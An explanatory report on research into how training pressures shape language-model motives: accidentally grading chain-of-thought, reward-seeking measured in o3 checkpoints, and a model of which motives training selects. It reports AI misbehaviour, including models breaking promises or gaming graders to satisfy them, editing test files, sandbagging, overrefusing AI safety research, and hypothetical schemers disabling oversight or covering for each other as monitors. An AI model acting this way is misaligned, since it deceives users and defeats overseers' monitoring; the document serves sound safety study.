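People noticed the goblins and the flattery because both showed up in ordinary use. A weaker pressure could change something that hardly anyone looks at, and developers would need measurements to find the change. Developers have publicly reported attempting such measurements for one kind of accident. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their training runs had accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to graders, which both companies try to avoid.

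### Graders that saw the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, or chain of thought, before it answers. Staff and automated monitors read this text for signs of cheating and other misbehaviour. If a grader reads it too, training may favour reasoning that looks good to the grader, making the text weaker evidence about the model. OpenAI therefore aims not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

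Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. (An episode, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task.) The affected episodes were limited to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

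OpenAI found its own cases after it built a system to detect this kind of error and ran it on past training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the error also reached GPT-5.4 Instant, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw OpenAI's post in draft. The review gives a share of 8% for all three Anthropic models. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic estimated in August that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring that below 0.1%.

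These shares measure exposure, which creates pressure only if the reasoning affects the score. A program that checks a spreadsheet for the right total will ignore any reasoning it receives, but a preference model (another name for a reward model) could easily react to it. Anthropic says the exposed reward code included preference models in some cases, but doesn't say how many. The pressure on Mythos Preview could therefore have been stronger or weaker than on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

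### How OpenAI looked for an effect

OpenAI measured how often graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't. Because any two graders sometimes disagree, it also compared, as a baseline, two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. The rate of agreement was about the same in both comparisons, so access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards.

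The company also tracked a monitorability score during the affected stages of training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. In one type of test, researchers change something about a task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer. The score is

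score = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains. A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages.

OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the accident had not affected the score. It didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

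OpenAI also described separate experiments that put various amounts of pressure on models' reasoning. The pressure did not noticeably change the properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning was. In all but one of the experiments, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any of the released models, so the smaller amount in those models probably had no noticeable effect on these properties either.

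### A small effect in a very large run

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It still worries that the grader might have reacted to the reasoning too weakly for these tests to detect, but strongly enough to matter over a very large run. The monitorability score might also not measure the resulting change.

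In the review's example, a model mentions a power-seeking goal in its reasoning in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores. The grader marks down those trajectories and treats all the others normally. Over the course of training, the model stops mentioning the goal. The share of all trajectories in which the grader's reaction matters is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too large.) The rest of the reasoning stays the same, so the monitorability score does too.

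A comparison of graders could easily miss a goal mentioned in only 0.1% of affected trajectories. A random sample of 1,000 of them would contain no mention of the goal about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). If the sample did contain one or two such trajectories, their lower scores would barely move the average. Reading the trajectories for unusual statements would be a better test, and Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's staff or automated monitors may well have noticed such goals at this rate. OpenAI staff told the reviewers they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

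The review also considers a grader that reacts slightly to many kinds of reasoning. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of answers because their prompts differ, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. The grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, so the reasoning would affect its score in 1% of those, or 1.5 in 10,000 of all trajectories. The review mistakenly prints this figure for the rarer trait.

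Whether such small fractions matter depends on the size of the run. Redwood Research guesses that the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the grader's reaction would matter for about 1.5 billion tokens in the 1% case and about 150 million for the power-seeking goal. The reviewers think that even a run scaled down by their printed figure could be larger than the runs in almost all published research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. Correcting the arithmetic makes the scaled-down run ten times smaller for the power-seeking goal. Outsiders don't know the size of the full run well enough to say whether the scaled-down run would still be larger than the published ones.

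Scaling the run down like this assumes that weak pressures add up in proportion to their strength. The policy gradient gives a reason to expect this. Write the reward as R = T + εC, where T depends on the task, C depends on the reasoning, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The expected update is then

E[ T · ∇log π ] + ε · E[ C · ∇log π ]

The second term is ε times the update that would come from grading the reasoning alone. If ε is 0.0001, training on N trajectories should therefore change the reasoning about as much as grading only the reasoning on 0.0001 × N trajectories.

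The effect depends on the ratio of standard deviations, ε, rather than the share of variance, ε², which is one part in 100 million. A pressure can therefore account for almost none of the variation in rewards and still add up over a long training run.

Detecting the same pressure in an experiment is harder. If each paired comparison of scores had as much random noise as the reward itself, detecting an average shift of ε standard deviations would take about (2/ε)² comparisons, or 40,000 for a shift of 0.01 and 400 million for a shift of 0.0001. Good pairing reduces the noise, since both graders score the same transcript, but an effect can easily be too small for a practical test to detect and still accumulate in training.

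The proportional rule holds for a plain policy gradient with small steps. Real training differs in several ways, some of which, such as a drift penalty, would stop a weak pressure from building up. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against the rule but suspects that the reinforcement learning teams at the leading companies know much more about it.

The experiments with larger doses partly answer this worry because they measure the effect of training directly instead of assuming a scaling rule. The reviewers find them compelling for the properties that OpenAI examined. But pressure may change some properties faster than others, and changes in how confident the reasoning sounds may not reliably predict whether a rare kind of statement disappears. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly concerning, at around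 3%. Even if that happened, it expects monitors would probably still catch harmful actions about as well as before. The main loss would be evidence about what the models were inclined to do.

### Why outsiders can't settle it

Knowing how much reinforcement learning the run included would do most to resolve the dispute, but OpenAI keeps that figure private for commercial reasons. The review was also unsure whether the 1.5% referred to all of the reinforcement learning or only part of it. A more useful measurement would be the average difference between rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Redwood Research asked for this figure because it would give a direct estimate of ε. Rates of agreement between graders can't provide that estimate because they don't measure how large the disagreements are.

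After reading the reviewers' first draft, OpenAI added answers to their most important questions. How persuasive its case is still depends on how much a reader trusts the company. According to the review, the case looks very reasonable if one assumes that the missing details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade. The reviewers' own view is closest to a middle position that sets aside claims made without evidence.

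### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

The same methods apply to any behaviour that might have come from an unplanned pressure. A paired comparison changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. The goblin audit did not do this. Anthropic describes a model that refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts caused the refusals, and traced the problem to an imbalance between existing sets of training data. They fixed it by correcting the imbalance, without training the model on any AI safety research.

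That comparison tested the finished model. When developers compare graders instead, as OpenAI did, they learn the direction and rough strength of the pressure, but not whether it changed the model. They can also miss a reaction that occurs only on rare inputs, unless they search for those inputs.

Tracking a behaviour over checkpoints shows when it changed, which can rule out causes that came later. But the measurement itself can change during a run. OpenAI saw the monitorability score on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) fall late in a large reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues later showed that the fall was an artefact.

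For each question, the researchers had sampled 30 answers with a change designed to induce sandbagging and 30 without it. They kept a question if the behaviour was more common with the change. When the change has no effect, about half of the questions pass this filter by chance. Late in the run the model seldom sandbagged, so many of the remaining "cases" were ordinary mistakes, and the monitor correctly found no sandbagging in their reasoning.

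To fix this, the researchers used 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect on a question was clearly larger than chance, and the rest to calculate the score. Using the same samples for both would exaggerate the effect, as publishing the best of 27 leaderboard scores does. Fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, so the researchers no longer report a score for that part of the run. This removes a false alarm but leaves no scores for the period when the behaviour had become rare.

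Even a real change between checkpoints can have several causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-written data all affect its indirect measures of monitorability. Redwood Research thinks two indirect routes could easily have mattered more than the accidental grading: rewards for a model's answers, which can also change its reasoning, and fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models, which can pass on their flaws.

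Removing the suspected pressure and retraining gives the most direct evidence about cause, but it is expensive, and two runs can differ by chance. When OpenAI studied the effect of model size, it trained each model only once, so it could not tell whether the medium-sized model was off the trend only because of variation between runs. Such variation can be large. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), gpt-oss-120b's monitorability score on one task was 0.23 ± 0.17 over three runs. If 0.17 is a standard deviation, two single runs with identical settings would typically differ by about 0.24, which is more than the average score. A single rerun can therefore rule out a big effect but gives little evidence about a small one.

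Retraining can also leave the cause in place. If a habit has entered the fine-tuning data, as the goblins had by the time of GPT-5.5, removing the reward won't remove the habit. Anthropic gives a similar example for reasoning, in which Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Rerunning the training without the 2026 error would still train the model on those transcripts.

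Some researchers try to trace a behaviour to particular training examples instead. Real training data come with no record of which examples caused which behaviour, so *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixes a small set of harmful examples into a large set of benign ones and checks whether its method ranks the planted examples highest. This is a fair test for behaviour that comes from a few bad examples, but it is less informative about behaviour that comes from a slight imbalance across thousands of individually harmless examples. Anthropic lists such imbalances as a separate source of misalignment.

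Planting a known cause could also help answer Redwood Research's question about scale. Redwood's reviewers want OpenAI to repeat its experiments with properties closer to the ones that worry them. A harmless version could start with a model that uses an odd word in 0.1% of its reasoning and a grader that penalises the word in 1.5% of trajectories. Researchers could then test the proportional rule directly by counting how many trajectories it takes for the word to become rarer at several strengths of penalty.

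## Does a model come to pursue the reward it was trained on?

Reward is usually the strongest pressure on a model in reinforcement learning, but Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a capable model will not necessarily try to get as much of it as possible. In 2026, however, researchers found that some language models adjust their behaviour to what they believe a grader rewards, and that this tendency grew over one training run.

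### The robot and the button

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner points out that reward in a policy gradient algorithm is a number that multiplies an update. It strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, and the model doesn't have to receive this number as an input. Turner suggests calling it a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" implies something pleasant that an agent would naturally want.

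In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot succeeds, the computations running inside it are probably about rubbish. Each press strengthens those computations, and after many presses the robot is good at finding rubbish and binning it.

Suppose the robot then learns what the button does. Whether it presses the button itself depends on the computations it already has, and training has strengthened those about rubbish but none about buttons. A sufficiently thoughtful robot could also foresee that pressing the button would make it keep pressing and neglect the rubbish. That result is bad by its current standards, so it has a reason not to press. Turner thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward systems directly for the same reason. They have come to care about other things, such as their dogs, and don't want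 to stop caring about them.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't have to produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. In the red-door mazes, for instance, agents earn the same reward whether they want the reward itself, a door or anything red.

Theorems also prove that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume more thorough exploration than real agents carry out. A robot that never presses the button never gets the update that would reinforce pressing it. If it pressed the button by accident early in training, it would get that update, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

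The conclusion is narrower than the essay's title. Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". The argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and Turner allows that agents may have a weaker, secondary interest in reward, as many people seem to. Turner also allows that an agent could come to value reward in the stronger sense if it already acts on thoughts about reward and the action is rewarded, because the update then strengthens those thoughts too.

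### A model that has read about graders

The robot in Turner's example starts training with no knowledge of reward, but a language model has already been pretrained on text about exams, unit tests and reinforcement learning. Thoughts about a grader can therefore occur in its first rewarded answers, and training can reinforce them from then on. Turner says in the essay that it does not analyse pretrained language models, and has since accepted that they weaken this part of the argument.

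Reward-directed thinking may also help with more kinds of task than most habits do. Turner's essay raises this possibility too. Suppose that training covers 1,000 kinds of task, with 100 attempts at each. Training has at most 100 chances to strengthen a trick that helps with only one kind of task. Working out what the grader checks can help with every kind, so if the model does this in 2% of the 100,000 attempts, training has 2,000 chances to strengthen it.

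However, working out what the user wants is just as general, so broad training favours both strategies over narrow tricks, but neither over the other. They score differently only when the grader and the user disagree. If that happens in 3% of tasks, a model that always satisfies the grader gets full marks, while one that always satisfies the user gets 97%. A flawed grader therefore gives reward-directed thinking a small but steady advantage.

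That calculation assumes that the model knows what the grader rewards. A model that guesses badly may score lower by trying to satisfy the grader than by doing the task. The advantage of reward-seeking should therefore grow as models get better at understanding their own training. This means the argument applies particularly to capable models, and it gives no reason to expect reward-seeking from a simple agent that has no concept of a grader.

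### The agents that ran past the coin

The early experiments used agents of that simple kind. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still played competently but generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

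This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but scores badly because it acts as if it had a different goal. CoinRun is close to a real version of the red-door example, but the red-door agent is assumed to be an inner optimiser, whereas Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate one.

An agent that only runs right will still hit many coins by accident, so the success rate can mislead. In a later study, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved and jumped right. The trained agent's small lead may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

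Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was running right or heading for the wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. PPO trains a second component, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses those predictions to compute updates. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent ran past the place where predicted reward was highest, so it was pursuing neither the reward nor a prediction of it.

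Other agents in the same study got a reward for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

Varying the training levels more, without changing the reward, largely fixed the CoinRun problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to learn to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere.

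These results support Turner's claim that a faultless reward can strengthen a model's tendency to pursue something that merely accompanies the reward. They can't show what happens in a model that knows it has a grader, because the CoinRun agents were small networks that learned only from pixels.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

The CoinRun agents failed by the standard of the reward that trained them. In reward hacking, the model scores highly on that standard, but in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It did this without any concept of a reward function.

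Reward-seeking concerns why a model acts as it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research define it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The term "grader" also covers automated tests and monitors that watch a model in use.

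Neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A coding model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about who checks the results, which is reward hacking without reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model with a careful grader may do honest, excellent work because such work scores well. It would then be indistinguishable from a model that does what its developers intend, until the two had reason to act differently.

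### Changing a model's beliefs

The simplest way to separate them is to describe a grader in the prompt whose criteria conflict with the user's request. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, for a random odd number, and included stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint answered 4. This method only sometimes works, because a capable model may recognise the set-up as a test. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was itself reward-seeking.

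The model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. On tests of this sort, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but chose actions intended to satisfy it in 39–42%, so in some cases they must have done this without discussing the grader.

The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents written as though a certain claim were true, and fine-tuned the model on them. For each party, about 4,600 documents described what it wanted. None showed an AI acting on that preference, so that the model couldn't just imitate the AI's behaviour.

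Most of the experiments used choices of programming style with no right answer: single or double quotation marks, a loop or a more compact way of building a list, and two ways of handling errors. A model has little reason to favour either option for its own sake, so a change in its choice is likely to reflect whose preference it is following.

Giving the model one new belief was not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotes, it may infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law on coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and complied with it.

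The solution was to put the two parties in conflict and train two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

where f is a feature such as double quotes, and the other party is a user or developer, or the EU law as a control.

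Suppose the first copy believes the grader wants double quotes and the developer wants single ones, and it uses double quotes in 70% of its programs. The second copy believes the reverse and uses double quotes in 40%. The gap is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer to the same extent would have a gap of −30. A model that always used double quotes out of habit would have a gap of 100 − 100 = 0, because the subtraction removes any habit the copies share.

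Percentages have little room to move near 0% and 100%, so the researchers also measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a rise from 40% to 70% is 1.25, while a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.40.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

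The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over all the tasks, grew from the first checkpoint to the last, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The estimated probability that it grew rounded to 1.000 in each case. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

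The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer exercises. In one set of tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank, and the researchers do not know why.

Another possible explanation is that the later checkpoints made more use of the documents. All four checkpoints could recall the new facts when asked directly, but the later ones brought them up more often while working. The gap still grew when the analysis included only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. This is a weak check, because on the ten task sets added to widen the study, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers. The study also did not test whether a "grader" is simply more closely associated with programming than a user or a manager is. Setting the grader against Python's official style guide would help rule that out.

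### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model needs a restricted tool to finish some code, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. Some copies of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

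| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew in log-odds, from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the increase doesn't depend on the choice of scale. In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, which meant going against the leadership. The gap was also small early in training and large later in a second test, in which a model comes under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

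Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents in favour of finishing the task did not make it much less honest. The documents that described a grader who rewards honesty changed its behaviour more, which would make sense if the model already expected graders to reward finished work. The early checkpoint broke its promise well below its usual rate in both conditions, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. This is another reason to compare the two copies with each other and not with the original model.

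### Checking the method on known cases

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. In the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but the method still failed one of its clearest tests.

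A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on the choice between loops and compact lists rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the one that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's staff already had the impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the training less deeply.

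The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of cheating would not explain why the models began to follow the grader's preferences about loops. The cause of the difference is also clearer here than between the o3 checkpoints, since each cheating model differs from its original by a known course of training. The comparison suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more attentive to graders in general, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning does this when cheating fails.

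*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results. Olmo's training may also have done less to encourage reasoning about graders. For now, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single o3 run.

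### Motives, and models that people use

The method cannot show why a model follows the grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Both motives produce the same gap, because in both cases the model does what it believes the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider class of motives that includes reward-seeking.

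The results also do not carry over directly to released models, because the o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training. Safety training might have replaced their reward-seeking with a real disposition to do what developers intend, or it might have taught them that graders reward honesty and left the reward-seeking in place. The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that graders reward honesty, so a low rate of dishonesty after safety training would be compatible with either outcome.

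Some evidence comes from released models. The original gpt-oss-120b showed the 33-point gap, though this covers one style choice on short problems. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. This doesn't show that the model was trying to please the grader.

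### How much of Turner's claim survives?

Turner predicted that agents would not value the reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". The grader gap can't test "intrinsically" because it doesn't separate ends from means. It doesn't establish "primarily" either, because it compares the grader with only three other parties, and other influences on the model could be stronger than all four. The experiments also concern a grader's preferences, which are not quite the same as the numerical signal the training algorithm receives.

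Turner also gives a more practical test, in which a "reward optimizer" is a model that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. None of the main experiments offers that choice. A program works equally well with single or double quotes, and the late checkpoint that broke its promise in order to please the grader also completed its task. The checkpoint that answered 4 to a request for an odd number came closer, but the researchers selected that transcript as an illustration, and one example can't show that a model makes that choice reliably.

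The prediction therefore remains open. Turner's account of the mechanism fits the new results well, since an update strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action, including thoughts about the grader if they helped. The 2022 essay gave reasons to expect such thoughts to be rare or weak in trained agents, but the o3 results count against those reasons for language models. Late in that run, the model's beliefs about the grader could determine whether it kept a promise, even if it did not value reward for its own sake.

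## Why can the same pressure leave a model with different motives?

A model may follow its grader for several reasons, all of which can earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, gives a method for working out which motives a training process favours and when it favours several equally.

### Following the arrows

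The essay starts from the principle that a cognitive pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads to its own selection. To apply this, one draws a graph of what the model's actions can cause. For a coding agent whose reward is the tests it passes plus a reward model's score, the graph is roughly

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

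If a pattern makes the agent check its code on empty inputs, more tests pass and the reward rises. The update then strengthens the computations behind the answer, including this pattern, which gives the pattern more influence on what the deployed model does. Any other pattern can be analysed the same way, by working out which actions it would lead to and how far those actions would raise its influence in deployment.

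A motive, in the essay's sense, is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result X. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't require any part of the network to resemble a desire. If an agent is good at getting X, and the things that bring about X also raise the reward, we can infer that training favours the pursuit of X without having to predict the agent's individual actions.

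The shortcut can mislead when there is more than one route to X. Suppose an agent pursues a high reward figure in the company's log files. As long as passing tests is the best way to raise that figure, the figure and the real reward rise together, and training favours the motive. If the agent learns to edit the logs, the figure rises but the reward used in the update does not, so training stops favouring the motive. How strongly training favours a motive therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as what it pursues.

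### Different reasons for the same answer

Suppose the agent has to write a function that passes 20 tests, one of which is faulty because it expects a wrong answer. The reward is the share of tests passed plus a reward-model score between 0 and 1, which is higher for reports of complete success. (The numbers are invented.) An agent with the intended motive writes a correct function, fails the faulty test and says so. It gets 0.95 for the tests and 0.80 from the reward model, or 1.75 in total. An agent that hardcodes the expected wrong answer and reports success gets 1.00 + 0.90 = 1.90.

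A *reward-seeker* hardcodes the answer because doing so raises the reward. The essay includes reward-seekers in a wider class of *fitness-seekers*, which pursue influence in deployment or something just before it in the graph. "Fitness" means success at being selected.

A *schemer* pursues something that comes after influence in the graph, such as having as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. It needs influence to get the paperclips and reward to get influence, so it hardcodes the answer too.

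A patchwork of narrow motives, which the essay calls a kludge, can produce the same answer without the model thinking about reward. One motive might be to make every test pass and another to sound confident. Each affects behaviour only in certain situations, and some may be fixed rules rather than goals. If training has tuned the mixture well, it gets as much reward as the other two.

Redwood Research adds a less familiar fitness-seeker, which pursues only the return on its current action. In basic policy-gradient training, the return determines how strongly an update reinforces the action at step t:

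Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, and an agent that cares only about its current action behaves just like one that cares about the whole task. Rewards given at several steps, or limits on how far each action's probability can move, can separate the two.

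The flawed reward puts the intended motive at a disadvantage here. In the idealised formula for reinforcement learning, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(βd). Suppose each motive fully determines the agent's answer, and the intended motive starts 99 times as likely as reward-seeking. The difference of 0.15 cuts those odds to about 5 to 1 when β = 20, and to about 1 to 4 when β = 40. Reward-seeking and scheming earn the same reward, so their relative odds don't change.

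Real models have a mix of motives, and they may never try the answer that would get more reward. The essay suggests that this is why many current models finish training without learning certain cheats that would have been rewarded. An update may also change a belief instead of a motive. An agent that wants to do what its developers want could come to believe that they want the faulty test to pass. If so, telling it clearly that they don't should stop it from hardcoding.

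Developers can make the intended motive more competitive by fixing the test or changing the instructions. If they instruct the agent to make every test pass, including faulty ones, an agent that follows instructions also earns 1.90. A technique called inoculation prompting is based on this idea.

### What each motive leads to in use

These motives lead to different behaviour once the model is doing real work. A schemer would try to gain lasting power, for instance by disabling oversight or influencing how the company trains later models. On familiar tasks, a patchwork would probably behave much as it did in training, but in an unfamiliar situation its behaviour would depend on which of its narrow motives happened to apply.

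It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do when there is no reward to get. It might act on the possibility that it is still in training, however unlikely that seems. Or it might give less weight to reward as it becomes more confident that training is over, so its other motives, good or bad, would matter more. Redwood Research thinks the length of an episode matters too. An agent that treats a single programming task as the whole episode has little chance to seize control of its own reward, but it would have much more if it treated months of deployment as one episode.

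Motives also affect whether one copy of a model can safely monitor another. A reward-seeking monitor has a reason to report the other copy's misbehaviour, since it gets rewarded for doing so. Copies of a schemer share a goal, so they have a reason to cover for each other. A model that wants to stay in deployment falls somewhere between the two, because a report could lead the company to withdraw the model both copies run on.

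Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that current misbehaviour increasingly looks like fitness-seeking, though still somewhat incoherent. Its examples include hardcoding test cases, training on the test set and playing down problems in finished work. The near-term danger is that such a model does well only where someone can check its work. Its AI safety research could look excellent but be poor, because such research is hard to check. Its work on AI capabilities would suffer less, because experiments soon show whether a change helped.

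Reward-seekers would also be easier to redirect than schemers. If a reward-seeker trusts what developers say about the reward, they can change what it aims for just by telling it how they will score its work. Redwood Research advises developers to be honest about this, since a model that learns from its experience in deployment could find out that they misled it and stop believing them.

How often a model cheats does not show which motive it has, because a reward-seeker, a schemer and a patchwork would all cheat when cheating gives them an advantage. In its tests, the UK AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules prohibit. The institute did not prompt any of the models to cheat. It uses another language model to look for cheating in the full record of reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as lower bounds because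 this monitor can miss cases.

### What breaks the tie

When several motives earn the same reward, which one the model develops depends on inductive bias and on what the model was like beforehand. The essay calls these influences implicit priors.

Pretraining is probably the most important of them today. A language model's pretraining data includes a lot of text about helpful assistants and what developers want from them, so the intended motive may be prominent from the start. According to the essay, pretraining will probably have less influence as companies do more reinforcement learning.

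Simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming over a patchwork of narrow goals, because one goal that applies everywhere could take fewer parameters to represent. Training on varied tasks pushes in the same direction. However, a goal that is simple to state may need complicated machinery to pursue, and training has to find parameters for both the goal and the machinery.

Speed, by contrast, favours motives that require less reasoning. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal, a reward-seeker can skip that step, and a narrow habit needs hardly any reasoning at all. If developers penalise long answers, slow reasoning lowers reward and speed is an ordinary selection pressure. Even without a penalty, there may be some bias towards quick methods, because a network can do only a limited number of successive calculations for each token.

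The order of learning can also matter. Suppose a schemer gets the most reward it can on every training task. It never uses the reasoning that would lead it to give up reward for its real goal, so that reasoning may fade, leaving a reward-seeker. An agent that tries a crude cheat early on and is caught and penalised may never try a subtler one that would have gone unnoticed.

These arguments support different conclusions, and none comes with a measurement of how large its effect is. When a reader of the essay asked whether anyone had recently tested them, Mallen knew of little such work.

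### Objections to the model

The example of the early cheat also raises an objection. If each update depends heavily on the patterns left by earlier updates, a single graph of what earns reward will not predict the result, and one would have to follow the whole history of training. The essay describes this kind of path dependence as somewhat plausible and accepts that, if it is common, its model will not be very helpful.

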